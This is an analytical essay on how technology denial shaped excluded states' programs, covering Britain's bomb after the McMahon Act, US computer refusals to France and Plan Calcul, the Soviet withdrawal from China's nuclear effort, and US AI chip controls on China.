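# Technology denial and self-reliance: how excluded states' weapons and chip programs responded, 1946–2026

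## What technology denial is and how its effects can be measured

Technology denial occurs when a supplier refuses to provide, or stops providing, goods, knowledge or help to a particular state while others may still have them. The United States stopped sharing its atomic weapons work with Britain in 1946. The Soviet Union withdrew its help from China's nuclear program in 1959 and 1960. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The state denied a technology, or excluded state, can go without it, get it another way, or build its own. Replacing foreign supply with domestic design and production is called indigenization. Governments and scholars have argued since the 1940s over whether denial speeds up indigenization, and whether the time a supplier gains is worth the risk of facing a more independent rival later.

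Denial takes several forms. During the Cold War, a Western committee known as CoCom coordinated export controls on communist states. The US government keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations to which exporters need a licence to send controlled goods, and officials often presume that they will refuse it. A supplier can also call its engineers home. In *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*, Goswami (2026) distinguishes attempts to keep a technology away for good from attempts to delay it long enough to bring the other side to the bargaining table, and argues that each attempt must be judged against its own aim. A five-year delay may be a success if the aim was to force negotiations, but it is a failure if the aim was permanent denial.

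Much of the disagreement about results comes from confusing two quantities. Usable capability is what a state can actually deploy, counting imports, stockpiles and smuggled goods. Independent capability is what it could still make if all foreign supply stopped. The Chinese firm Huawei designs AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models. The research organization Epoch AI estimated that in 2026 Huawei would produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as the US firm Nvidia, even counting accelerators with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that accelerators depend on, Huawei's share could stay at around 1% through 2028. According to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*, the analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had also stockpiled over 2.9 million processor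 dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. A count of finished Huawei accelerators in 2025 therefore partly measured Taiwanese rather than Chinese manufacturing.

Independent capability is harder to measure than its definition suggests, because the result depends on the time since the cut-off. A plant full of imported machines keeps running the day after the supplier leaves, but it runs less well once the spare parts are gone.

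### What a bomb program and a chip program have to master

The main burden of a bomb program is producing fissile material, which is enriched uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, and weapon designers generally want around 90%, so the program must separate two isotopes that are almost identical chemically and differ only slightly in mass. The plutonium route needs a reactor, which turns some of its uranium into plutonium, and a plant to extract the plutonium from intensely radioactive spent fuel. The program also needs a weapon design, precisely shaped explosives and a means of delivery. The difficulty of enrichment depends on the method. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) shows this with a comparison that the blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) reproduces. The wartime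 gaseous-diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, employed some 12,000 people at its peak and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year using gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate the isotopes. Such a plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run off one diesel generator, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

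A chip program has a series of such burdens, and the weakest step limits its output. Engineers first design the circuit, using specialized software. A fabrication plant then builds it up in layers on a silicon wafer, using lithography machines to print each layer's pattern with light. The most advanced chips need EUV lithography, which uses extreme ultraviolet light. A plant without it has to print the finest layers in several passes on older machines, which lowers throughput and raises cost. An AI accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the accelerator busy. As of November 2026, no Chinese manufacturer could produce this memory in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*. Output also depends on yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Defects are spread roughly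 evenly across a wafer, so yield drops exponentially as chips get larger. A process that gives 50% good dies at 400 square millimetres would give only about 32% at 665. Huawei's accelerator dies went from roughly the larger size in 2025 to roughly the smaller in 2026, and Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason. Finally, software determines how much of a chip's theoretical speed its users get, and Huawei's software is far less mature than Nvidia's.

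The two kinds of program also differ in how fast the technology they need changes. In a passage quoted in Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), Kemp wrote that the technologies needed for nuclear weapons "have remained static" while states' own abilities have grown. A state that reproduces a 1960s centrifuge still has a route to a bomb. A chipmaker, however, is trying to match the frontier, the best technology available anywhere at a given time, and a processor that matched it six years ago may be worth little today.

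### How denial could speed a program up, and how it could slow one down

Denial most directly helps domestic makers by giving them customers at home. While foreign goods are on sale, local buyers have good reason to prefer them, and domestic makers miss out on the orders and complaints from which they would learn. The Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* (2024) describes this in China, where technology companies with international ambitions were reluctant to buy from a lagging domestic chip industry until US controls left them no choice. Denial can also attract state money, since a shortage turns an industrial-policy project into a security problem that the leadership must address. It can redirect talent as well. The same article predicts that Huawei will send its engineers to improve its Chinese suppliers instead of relying on foreign ones. Finally, denial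 can strengthen political resolve. Since the 1960s, sanctions researchers have written about a "rally around the flag" effect, in which outside pressure unites people behind the government it was supposed to weaken.

I should be plain about how strong this evidence is.

The Stimson article relies on interviews and on remarks by investors and executives with money at stake, so it makes the mechanism plausible but does not measure how large its effect is.

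Denial also causes losses. A program cut off from foreign components, materials and machines has to stop, find substitutes or make its own. It also loses the chance to learn from visiting engineers, training places and shared research. The harm from that loss depends on how much the state was still learning from the supplier. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) tests this for China by tracing the science behind Chinese patents to the countries that produced it, since restrictions on access to US science can do little harm to inventors who draw mostly on Chinese science.

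Duplicated effort is a loss even when the program succeeds. Engineers who reinvent a part that others already sell have less time to invent something else, and Goswami counts this sort of delay and higher spending among the effects of denial on India's space program. Duplication could be extremely expensive in chips. *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (2021), by the consultancy BCG and the US industry's trade association, SIA, estimated that fully self-sufficient regional supply chains would need $0.9–1.2 trillion of extra upfront investment. That figure covers the world's chipmaking regions together and comes from an industry with an interest in open trade, but even a fraction of it is a lot for one state. Finally, denial removes foreign competition, so the captive customers who keep a domestic maker in business have no other supplier if its products are poor.

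Continuing to supply a state with technology can restrain it as well as help it, so a supplier that refuses everything gives up some leverage. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that civilian nuclear programs make a state more technically able to build a bomb, but also make a parallel weapons program easier to detect and sanctions more damaging.

### Why success after a refusal proves little

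To determine whether a denial sped up a state's program, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it, since this counterfactual can't be observed. With foreign help, the state might have succeeded sooner, at about the same time, later, or not at all. The denial brought success forward only in the last two cases. Knowing that the state succeeded after a supplier refused to help isn't enough to establish which case applies.

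China's chip drive shows how easily estimates of denial's effects can go wrong. According to a Stimson Center article, Chinese strategy papers discussed dependence on foreign semiconductors in 2009, and a national investment fund set up under a 2014 guideline raised roughly $20 billion, with another $32 billion in 2019. All of this came before the controls of October 2022. The article argues that the early results were unimpressive and that the controls changed the incentives. The controls may have done so, but eight years of investment might also have started to produce results around then. The article also cites corruption investigations as a sign of new urgency, but these took place in the summer of 2022, after earlier US measures against Huawei and before the October rules.

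Comparing excluded states with other states raises a different problem because suppliers do not refuse at random. They refuse the states that worry them, which tend to be those already trying hardest, with capable engineers and a government willing to fund the work. Such states would probably have advanced faster than the rest even without denial, so a simple comparison makes denial appear to speed up progress. The choice of technology can bias the comparison the other way. If suppliers withhold the technologies that are hardest to copy, slow progress may be due more to that difficulty than to the refusal.

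Nooruddin (2002), in *Modeling Selection Bias in Studies of Sanctions Efficacy*, addressed a version of this problem for economic sanctions. Earlier studies had looked only at sanctions that governments imposed, about a third of which achieved their goals, and so left out disputes in which a government considered sanctions and decided against them. Nooruddin modelled both steps together for US sanctions after 1945, with about 3,800 observations on whether Washington imposed a sanction and 204 on whether it worked. The unmeasured factors in the two steps had a correlation of −0.85, meaning that those that made Washington more likely to impose a sanction also tended to make it less likely to succeed. This estimate does not carry over to technology denial, which usually tries to withhold a capability rather than extract a concession, but studies of denial face the same selection problem.

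Such studies may miss a whole group of successes in nuclear history. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that since the late 1970s, when US legislation made the threat of sanctions credible, sanctions have deterred states from starting nuclear weapons programs but have failed to stop programs already under way. In his account, states that depended heavily on the United States had too much to lose, so only insulated, inward-looking regimes went ahead. Their programs were the ones sanctioned, which made sanctions look useless. His evidence combines statistics on countries from 1950 to 2000 with studies of South Korea and Taiwan. It concerns the threat of sanctions more than the refusal of equipment, but it is a reason not to study only the states that carried on.

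A good comparison group can deal with part of this. Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group, which removes any trend common to both. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) could use this method in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* because US officials had dropped some products from a draft control list, so Chinese importers of those products could serve as the comparison group. Bomb programs are harder to compare because they are few and secret, and each had its own politics. Estimates of what would have happened without the refusal therefore have to come from plans and timetables that predate it, and from similar states that kept their suppliers.

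### Three outcomes to track, and a worked example

Three outcomes are worth following in every case: the date of first success, the distance from the frontier, and the cost.

The date when a state first makes a technology is the easiest measure to find, but also the one most easily overrated. For example, TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) found that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made an advanced smartphone processor without EUV lithography, but judged the process unsuitable for large data-center chips because too few of them would work.

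The technological gap between an excluded state and the leader can fairly be measured in years or in output, but the two measures can give very different impressions of its size. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's best 2026 chip has about half the arithmetic performance of an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022, which puts it roughly four years behind. It also estimates that Huawei's total output of computing power is about one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

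Cost includes money, waste, and the other work that scarce engineers could have done. The Chinese memory maker CXMT planned to start producing an advanced high-bandwidth memory with yields of only 20% to 30%, compared with around 70% at South Korea's SK Hynix, according to people quoted in The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. That will count as an expensive first success.

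An example with invented numbers shows how these measures can diverge. Suppose the frontier starts at 100 and grows 30% a year, while the state's domestic capability starts at 10. If the supplier allows imports, the state can buy the best technology available, and its domestic capability grows 20% a year. If the supplier refuses, the state has only what it makes, but its domestic capability grows 50% a year. In a third case, refusal raises that growth only to 25%. "Years behind" means how long ago the frontier was at the level domestic industry has now reached. At the start, the state is 8.8 years behind.

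| After five years | Usable capability | Independent capability | Domestic industry's years behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imports allowed, 20% growth | 371 | 25 | 10.3 |
| Imports denied, 50% growth | 76 | 76 | 6.0 |
| Imports denied, 25% growth | 31 | 31 | 9.5 |

With 50% growth under denial, the state's usable capability after five years is about 76 instead of 371, a loss of four-fifths. But its independent capability is 76 instead of 25, about three times as much. A defender of the refusal and a critic of it can both be right, because the defender is looking at the usable column and the critic at the independent column. Denial also leaves the supplier with no imports to cut off as leverage. If it had allowed imports and then cut them off in year five, the state's usable capability would have dropped immediately from 371 to 25.

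Whether the excluded state ever catches up depends on the growth rates. The time it takes is the logarithm of the initial gap divided by the logarithm of the ratio of the growth factors:

$$t = \frac{\ln(100/10)}{\ln(1.5/1.3)} \approx 16 \text{ years}$$

With 40% growth instead of 50%, the answer is about 31 years. With 25% growth, domestic industry never catches up because the frontier grows faster, though it still ends up somewhat stronger than it would have been with imports. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the growth rate under denial, which has to be compared with the rate without denial, a counterfactual that nobody can observe.

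The example also leaves out stockpiles and smuggling, which would lift the usable figure above 76, at least for a while. Real programs rarely grow at a steady rate for 16 years. Copying known designs can make the early years fast, and progress may slow as the state nears the frontier and has fewer designs left to copy.

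## Allies refused: Britain's bomb after 1946 and France's bomb and computers in the 1960s

Britain was working on an atomic bomb years before the United States refused to help, so its earlier plans give some idea of what it would have done without the refusal. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might need as little as 1 to 10 kilograms of pure uranium-235. The government authorized a weapons project, code-named Tube Alloys, in August 1941. Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Britain joined its effort to the much larger Manhattan Project in the United States. British scientists worked on separating uranium isotopes and, at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, on bomb design. They came home knowing a good deal about designing a plutonium bomb but much less about making plutonium, because the Americans had kept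 them away from the production reactors at Hanford in Washington State.

### What the McMahon Act took from Britain

On 1 August 1946, President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act after its Senate sponsor. It barred American officials from sharing atomic secrets with any foreign government, including Britain, their wartime partner. Britain lost access to American data on reactors and enrichment plants and to later improvements in weapon design. It kept whatever its scientists remembered, and William Penney, who had been at Los Alamos, later led the design of the British bomb.

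British leaders already wanted a bomb before the McMahon Act passed. In December 1945, while Congress was still debating atomic legislation, Prime Minister Clement Attlee's ministers agreed to build a reactor to make plutonium. On 8 January 1947, a small cabinet committee formally decided to make bombs, and the government told Parliament only in May 1948. The ministers feared that the United States would retreat into isolationism and that Britain would cease to be a great power, and they resented the American withdrawal from the wartime agreement. Attlee later said that Britain could not put itself wholly in American hands. Only part of this reasoning depended on the McMahon Act, since a friendlier law would not have removed the fear of American isolationism.

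The refusal probably had more effect on the kind of program Britain chose. With full cooperation, Britain might have settled for a share of a joint stockpile. In 1949 the two governments discussed concentrating production in North America, but the talks failed after Klaus Fuchs was arrested in February 1950. Fuchs, a member of the British team at Los Alamos, had spied for the Soviet Union. Without a partner, Britain had to produce everything for its bomb itself, from the reactors to the explosives.

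Britain tested a plutonium device off Western Australia on 3 October 1952, five years and nine months after the cabinet committee's decision. Because the United States refused to help, British engineers had to work out for themselves how to run production reactors and extract plutonium, which the Americans had been doing since the war. Production was also slow, and Britain had only ten atomic bombs in 1955 and fourteen in 1956. The McMahon Act therefore seems to have made an independent British capability more likely but also delayed it.

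### Whether British success brought the Americans back

The British government hoped that the 1952 test would persuade Washington to restore the partnership, but it did not. Four weeks after the British test, the United States tested its first thermonuclear device, which put Britain years behind again. Thermonuclear bombs, or hydrogen bombs, get much of their energy from fusion and can be far more powerful than fission bombs. Winston Churchill's cabinet decided to develop one in July 1954, after his Defence Policy Committee concluded that Britain must stay a world power with influence in international councils.

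The date of Britain's first successful hydrogen bomb test matters because American policy was changing in the same months. Billaud and Journé (2008), in *The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb*, put it at 15 May 1957, the date of the first test in a Pacific series called Grapple, but that device produced only about 300 kilotons, well short of the megaton its designers wanted. The Grapple X test of 8 November 1957 was the first full success, and a test in April 1958 drew most of its energy from fusion.

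Washington had begun to relent before Grapple X. Under Project E, set up in 1957, it agreed to provide American bombs for British aircraft until Britain had enough of its own. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957, and three weeks later President Eisenhower and Prime Minister Harold Macmillan agreed to pool more of their scientific work. Eisenhower promised to ask Congress to change the law, and Congress did so in 1958. The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July. The agreement, which Macmillan called "the Great Prize", took effect on 4 August and allowed them to exchange nuclear materials, technology and weapons information.

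Britain still needed its own weapons work to get that agreement. The amended law allowed the United States to share weapon design information only with an ally that had already made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons, and in 1958 Britain was the only ally that had. But a successful test wasn't enough by itself. Britain's 1952 test had not reopened cooperation, and France got no such agreement after its first test in February 1960. According to the Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*, Eisenhower was willing to share nuclear weapons technology with France, but the Atomic Energy Act prevented it and other officials resisted loosening the law. In late 1957, Eisenhower badly wanted to draw on allied science, and Britain had a program worth cooperating with.

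Britain then gave up much of the independence it had built. It adopted an American warhead design for its own hydrogen bombs, carried out 24 nuclear tests in the United States between 1962 and 1991, and agreed in April 1963 to buy Polaris missiles for its submarines. This gave Britain a better usable nuclear force than it could have built alone, but it made Britain dependent on the country that had cut it off in 1946.

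### The computers that France could not buy

France wanted an independent nuclear force, and the United States objected to its independence as much as to its weapons. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964) set a policy of opposing additional states' nuclear forces unless those forces were assigned to a NATO force and targeted under NATO plans. Britain had accepted such terms for its Polaris submarines, but President Charles de Gaulle rejected them.

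In late 1964, Rusk explained in *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant* that Washington should deny France anything that would significantly help it acquire an independent strategic force or would make the United States look like a major collaborator, but should otherwise keep treating France as an ally. He wanted to approve a French request for 63 kilograms of uranium-235 because refusal would cause only "minor technical inconvenience" and would break faith with a 1959 agreement. He was undecided about two computer sales. He thought the main question was whether blocking them would slow the French program enough to justify interfering with private trade.

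Weapon designers use computers to simulate explosions that they can't easily test, and the French Atomic Energy Commission (CEA) was interested in the largest machines available. These included the CDC 6600 from the American firm Control Data, the fastest computer in the world in the mid-1960s. Mounier-Kuhn's *Les supercalculateurs* (2013) dates the refusal of an export licence to May 1965, while *Will US Export Restrictions Work?*, a commentary from the Indian economic research council NCAER, puts it in 1964. The later date is more plausible because Rusk was still undecided about the two sales in late November 1964.

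The refusal did not last long for civilian work. In October 1966 Michel Debré, the French finance minister, and Henry Fowler, the US treasury secretary, agreed on a compromise that let the civilian side of the CEA buy the computers. Mounier-Kuhn records that it acquired a CDC 6600 in October 1967 and an IBM 360/91 in 1968. The embargo stayed in place for the CEA's weapons division, the Direction des applications militaires (DAM). This separation was awkward to maintain because the weapons division was part of the same organization that owned the computers.

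The ban on computers for French weapons work was still causing confusion a decade later, as Lodal and Sonnenfeldt told Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, in the 1975 *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*. Kissinger had told the French in 1974 that Washington would look sympathetically on a request for a CDC 7600, the successor to the 6600. The Defense Department had indicated that it saw no problem, so the French ordered one. IBM protested because it had consistently heard that such sales were forbidden. When Control Data applied for a licence in July 1975, officials balked because their only guidance was the 1964 memorandum and the Debré–Fowler compromise. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt suggested letting the French buy one large American computer of any make, but Kissinger rejected it.

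By May 1976 Kissinger had changed his mind. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*, he recommended an exception for the CDC 7600. He argued that a refusal would offend the French and might slow their work "somewhat" but would not stop it, since they could try to combine several less advanced American computers they already had. Ford left the memorandum unmarked, so the rule was still in effect eleven years after the original refusal and nearly eight years after France had tested a hydrogen bomb.

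### A hydrogen bomb held up mostly by other things

France tested its first hydrogen bomb on 24 August 1968, eight and a half years after its first fission bomb. By Billaud and Journé's count, the same step took the United States a little over seven years, Britain under five, the Soviet Union four and China less than three. (Britain took just over five if Grapple X is counted as its first hydrogen bomb test.) Pierre Billaud, who directed the DAM's weapon design center at Limeil, near Paris, from 1962 to 1966, did not blame the missing computers for France's slow progress.

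He blamed the Defense Ministry first. It refused to fund thermonuclear research because it wanted simpler warheads for its bombers and missiles, and because the war in Algeria had left it short of money. De Gaulle agreed, and in May 1963 he confirmed the choice of large fission weapons for the planned missile submarines. The government did not officially support the hydrogen bomb until 1966, so for the first year after Washington refused to supply computers for it, the project was not a French priority.

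The designers also had powerful computers. Billaud and Journé write that these machines were "of U.S. origin", included an IBM Stretch, and left the designers better equipped in this respect than the Americans had been in the late 1940s. France had bought them before the refusal. The designers' problem was not knowing how to arrange the bomb so that its fusion fuel would burn. At first they put the fuel right next to the fission explosive, and their calculations gave disappointing results.

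Computing time was still scarce. In June 1965, a month after the date Mounier-Kuhn gives for the refusal, the head of Limeil's fusion branch asked for all the center's computing power to write a new simulation program, which he thought was the only sure way to solve the problem. Billaud considered the problem conceptual and could not drop the center's other work. He removed the branch head from his post. A CDC 6600 might have prevented the quarrel, and more simulations might have revealed the answer sooner. Billaud's account defends his own decision and his side in a long dispute with the ministry, but later events support it. The designers found the solution in 1967, helped by a tip from a foreign source, and the civilian CEA did not get its CDC 6600 until October of that year.

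The refusal may have set back France's hydrogen bomb by some months, but the evidence does not show that it caused most of the delay. There is also no sign that it sped up the work. French scientists had assumed since 1960 that they would go on to build a hydrogen bomb. The ministry changed its mind in 1966, when France also withdrew from NATO's military command, so the effect of the computer dispute is hard to separate from that of the wider quarrel.

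The United States then softened its policy toward France, as it had toward Britain, but did so in secret. President Nixon decided in February 1970 to help the French missile program. The Wilson Center attributes the decision to his and Kissinger's belief that a more effective French force would strengthen the American position against the Soviet Union. French officials credited the early help with saving them "time and money". In 1973 Defense Minister Robert Galley, who had previously run France's national computer program, asked for "negative guidance" on warhead design. He wanted American experts to tell French designers whether they were on the right track without giving them the design.

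### Plan Calcul and the case for blaming the refusal

De Gaulle approved that program, Plan Calcul, in July 1966. Its main instrument was a new company, the Compagnie internationale pour l'informatique (CII), formed at the end of that year. The NCAER commentary presents the American refusal as the background to the plan and notes that the government envisaged investing more than a billion francs. This is the usual account, and the timing makes it attractive, since the United States refused the licence in May 1965, fourteen months before the plan was approved.

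The French government was also worried because, in 1964, the American firm General Electric took control of Machines Bull, France's leading computer maker, which had run into financial trouble. *Plan Calcul* (2022), an article based on the program's archives, cites an official note on Bull from 31 January 1964 and the minutes of an interministerial committee four days later. Ministers were therefore dealing with the national computer industry more than a year before the licence refusal. The article treats the plan as part of de Gaulle's wider foreign policy, which opposed dependence on American technology whether or not Washington had blocked a particular sale.

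The plan's contents also suggest that the refusal was not its main cause. Mounier-Kuhn shows that the plan aimed for a mid-range line for business use and that its proposals for a large machine, called P4, were very vague, whereas a program to replace the CDC 6600 would have concentrated on very large scientific computers. The government also went ahead with the plan after the October 1966 compromise had given the civilian CEA access to the American machines.

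The export refusal, however, probably helped to sell Plan Calcul and perhaps brought it forward. Galley, whom de Gaulle's government put in charge of the plan, came from the CEA, and Henri Boucher, another of its promoters, directed the armed forces' scientific computing center. Both men knew what an export refusal could do, and the dispute gave them a vivid argument for spending public money. But the loss of Bull and de Gaulle's general policy would probably have produced some sort of computer program anyway.

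### Why the bomb succeeded and the computers did not

CII produced working computers, though one of its early models, the CII 10070, was an American design made under licence. Its most powerful machine, the Iris 80, announced in 1969, roughly matched the IBM 360/75 and 360/85, and customers took about a hundred. But in 1970 IBM announced a new generation, the System/370, to replace the line that CII had caught up with.

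French buyers also had plenty of choice. In 1969, by Mounier-Kuhn's count, France had 148 large computers of all makes, more than any other country except the United States. Control Data alone had 32 machines there, including seven from the same 6000 series as the forbidden model. The refusal affected only one kind of user, so it did not give CII the captive customers that a broader embargo might have. The state had to supply the demand instead. *Plan Calcul* describes how a government that had wanted an ordinary industrial company ended up as its funder, entrepreneur and client.

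That arrangement suited the bomb much better than it suited computers. The DAM had one customer, which did not expect to make a profit and could not buy a hydrogen bomb from anyone else. A hydrogen bomb was still worth having sixteen years after the first American one, while CII had to satisfy buyers who could compare its prices and software with IBM's every year. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CII, because the government gave the bomb program fewer rivals and an easier target. Still, it suggests that France needed more than the money and determination behind its bomb to build a competitive computer company.

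In 1975 the French government arranged to merge CII into Honeywell-Bull, the successor to the company General Electric had bought in 1964. The American firm Honeywell kept a large minority stake, and CII disappeared as a separate company in 1976. Nine years into the plan, the French weapons laboratory had still not found a domestic substitute for the machines the US government had refused it, and was asking for a CDC 7600.

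## China's nuclear program after the Soviet withdrawal of 1959–1960

Unlike Britain, which lost a research partner in 1946, China lost a supplier in 1960 that was designing and equipping most of its nuclear industry. China still tested an atomic bomb four years later, but its success may owe more to the five years of Soviet help before the withdrawal than to the withdrawal itself.

### What the Soviet Union supplied

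Shen and Xia (2012), in *Between Aid and Restriction*, traced Soviet nuclear aid to China through Chinese and Russian archives and interviews with participants. In October 1954 Mao Zedong told the visiting Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that he was interested in nuclear weapons. Khrushchev tried to dissuade him, arguing that Soviet weapons already protected China, but offered a small research reactor. Shen and Xia think he made the offer because he was competing for the Soviet leadership and wanted Mao's support.

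On 15 January 1955 Mao and other party leaders approved a weapons program. Mao told them that China must succeed now that it had Soviet help, and that it could also succeed alone. He was therefore committed to building a bomb more than four years before the Soviet Union withheld any help out of anger.

For the next two years the aid was officially for peaceful purposes. Soviet geologists helped look for uranium, and Soviet engineers helped build the reactor and a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator. Chinese physicists worked at a new joint institute at Dubna, near Moscow. In May 1957 a Soviet scientist, Evgeny Vorobyev, brought about a dozen specialists to the Institute of Physics in Beijing. By Shen and Xia's figures, the institute had around 60 nuclear physicists when he came and 6,000 when he left in November 1959, though the second number presumably includes many technicians and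 other staff. In April 1956 the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee had also ordered the transfer of about 10,000 graduates, officials, technicians and workers to atomic energy work.

Soviet aid for China's nuclear weapons began with an agreement of 15 October 1957. Shen and Xia see it as Khrushchev's thanks to Mao for backing him against senior colleagues who had tried to remove him that June. The Soviet government promised a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints, equipment for enriching uranium, and a first supply of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process as a gas. A second agreement, in September 1958, scheduled the industrial projects for completion in 1959 or 1960.

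The Soviet Union promised to help China build a total of 30 nuclear industrial projects. Between July 1955 and the end of 1959, it sent 233 experts to help with the initial design and construction of Chinese nuclear plants, and some 260 Chinese received training in nuclear engineering and design. Russian sources put the number of Soviet specialists much higher, at 640, and a former Chinese vice minister remembered more than 1,000 in his ministry alone. These higher counts may include specialists in other kinds of work.

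### What Moscow held back before the break

Khrushchev exaggerated when he told Japanese visitors in October 1964 that the Soviet Union had given China everything it asked for and kept no secrets. The Soviet specialists who lectured on the bomb could discuss only a 1951 design, and each could cover only the part he or she had worked on. Their superiors refused a proposal to share a more advanced device. Soviet negotiators also declined to provide technical material on nuclear-powered submarines, and the R-2 missiles China received had already left Soviet service.

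Some Soviet advisers went to China without being told what they could disclose. According to a Soviet report from 1957, they were so afraid of revealing secrets that they said nothing, or repeated what the Chinese had already read in newspapers. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who directed China's advanced weapons work, concluded that Moscow wanted China to copy outdated Soviet equipment and stay well behind.

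The most important gap was in uranium enrichment. The Soviet Union was helping China build a gaseous-diffusion plant at Lanzhou, in the northwest. Such a plant pumps uranium hexafluoride through porous barriers. Molecules containing the lighter isotope pass through slightly more often, so the plant has to repeat the step many times. Liu Yangqiong and Liu Jifeng, whose research Shen and Xia cite, found that the Soviet Union transferred advanced technology for the research reactor but not for the diffusion plant or its barriers. China was apparently getting an enrichment plant without learning how to make the barriers, its most difficult component. Had deliveries continued, China would have been able to enrich uranium but would have depended on Soviet parts to do it.

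### How the aid ended

In August 1958 Chinese artillery began shelling Jinmen, an offshore island held by the Nationalist government on Taiwan. Mao had not consulted Khrushchev, who feared that China would drag the Soviet Union into a war with the United States. China and the Soviet Union then quarrelled over an American Sidewinder missile, fired by a Taiwanese aircraft, that had landed in China without exploding. Soviet officials asked to examine it, but the Chinese put them off for months and then handed it over without a crucial part of its guidance system. Khrushchev withdrew an offer of missile technology and decided not to send the teaching model of the bomb.

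He did not tell the Chinese at first. Soviet officials asked them to build a secure storeroom for the model and then objected to its security. By one Russian account, the model and its documents sat in sealed railway cars under guard for about half a year because nobody had given an order to send them. On 20 June 1959, the Soviet Central Committee wrote to its Chinese counterpart that it was withholding the model and documents. The Soviet committee explained that Western governments might abandon talks on a nuclear test ban if they learned of the delivery, and suggested deciding what to do after about two years.

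The June letter suspended delivery of the bomb model but did not end other aid. The Soviet leaders wrote that their experts would concentrate on helping China produce fissile material. They argued that the delay would do no harm, because China would need at least two years to produce the material and would not need the weapon data before then. They also continued to offer other military technology. In February 1959 they had agreed to sell China naval vessels and missiles, and in September Khrushchev approved sending six more defence specialists. Shen and Xia therefore interpret the letter as a warning.

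After Soviet and Chinese leaders quarrelled again in October 1959, the Soviet Union slowed its deliveries and ordered its specialists to disclose less. In June 1960 it recalled its specialists at China's Institute of Atomic Energy. Five specialists in charge of installing equipment at Lanzhou left on 8 July, and by 23 August all the Soviet nuclear specialists had gone. They took important blueprints with them, although some left documents for their Chinese colleagues.

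By September 1960, only nine of the 30 promised projects were complete. Designs for 16 were finished or nearly finished, and 13 had all or nearly all their equipment. Another nine projects shut down because they lacked Soviet equipment and materials. Chinese engineers often had to restart work on others because they had not mastered the technology. Shen and Xia took these figures from China's official nuclear history, a letter from one of its editors, and a Chinese defence ministry document of May 1963, when the two countries were openly hostile. China had reason to emphasize the damage in all three sources, though a half-built industry is consistent with the promised completion dates.

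### Project 596

In July 1959 Premier Zhou Enlai told the officials in charge of the nuclear industry that China would start from the beginning and plan to develop the bomb in eight years. Their ministry, the Second Ministry of Machine Building, drew up a timetable that aimed for a breakthrough within three years, mastery of the technology within five, and a stock of bombs within eight. China later code-named its first bomb 596, for June 1959, so that the people working on it would remember the month of the Soviet letter.

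Nie was furious about the Soviet restrictions, but in a report of 3 July 1960 he told Mao that the pressure might become "the impetus for developing our science and technology". Two weeks later, Mao told a party meeting it was just as well that Khrushchev wouldn't provide advanced technology, because the debt would have been hard to repay.

Nie and Zhou still sought foreign technology while pursuing self-reliance. Nie wanted Chinese officials to keep asking for whatever the Soviet Union had agreed to provide, without begging for it, and to gather more technical intelligence from capitalist countries. Zhou wrote that China should buy essential technical materials from the West and acquire by "other means" whatever it could not buy.

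According to *China's Nuclear Programme*, the leadership decided in April 1960 to concentrate on enriched uranium rather than plutonium, mainly because the plutonium plant at Jiuquan, in the Gobi Desert, was progressing slowly. In July 1961 the Central Committee ordered other parts of the government to give the Second Ministry 86 senior scientific and engineering staff and 14 factory and mine directors and party secretaries. It also ordered them to hand over several equipment and instrument factories and an experienced mining team, and classed all the ministry's freight as military transport. In November 1962 Zhou took charge of a special commission that included seven vice premiers and seven ministers.

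### Finishing the Lanzhou plant

China began building the Lanzhou plant in 1958 with help from Soviet experts, on a site originally meant for an aircraft factory, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent nuclear specialists. When the experts left in August 1960, the building was complete and largely equipped, according to Swegle's *China's Historical Plutonium Production* (2021). US intelligence first identified the plant in September 1959, when construction was well advanced, according to the Federation of American Scientists. By early 1963, American analysts could see substantial progress but could not tell whether most of it came before or after the Soviet departure.

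After the Soviet withdrawal, the Lanzhou uranium enrichment plant had a largely equipped building but was still far from working. According to The China Project's *The story of China's first atomic bomb*, Chinese teams had to work out which half-assembled or hastily disabled Soviet equipment they could use, and they reassembled shredded Soviet documents for clues. Researchers led by Wang Chengshu completed the plant's theoretical design, according to Wikipedia's *Lanzhou uranium enrichment plant*. China also had to make the uranium hexafluoride that the Soviet Union had promised for the first runs.

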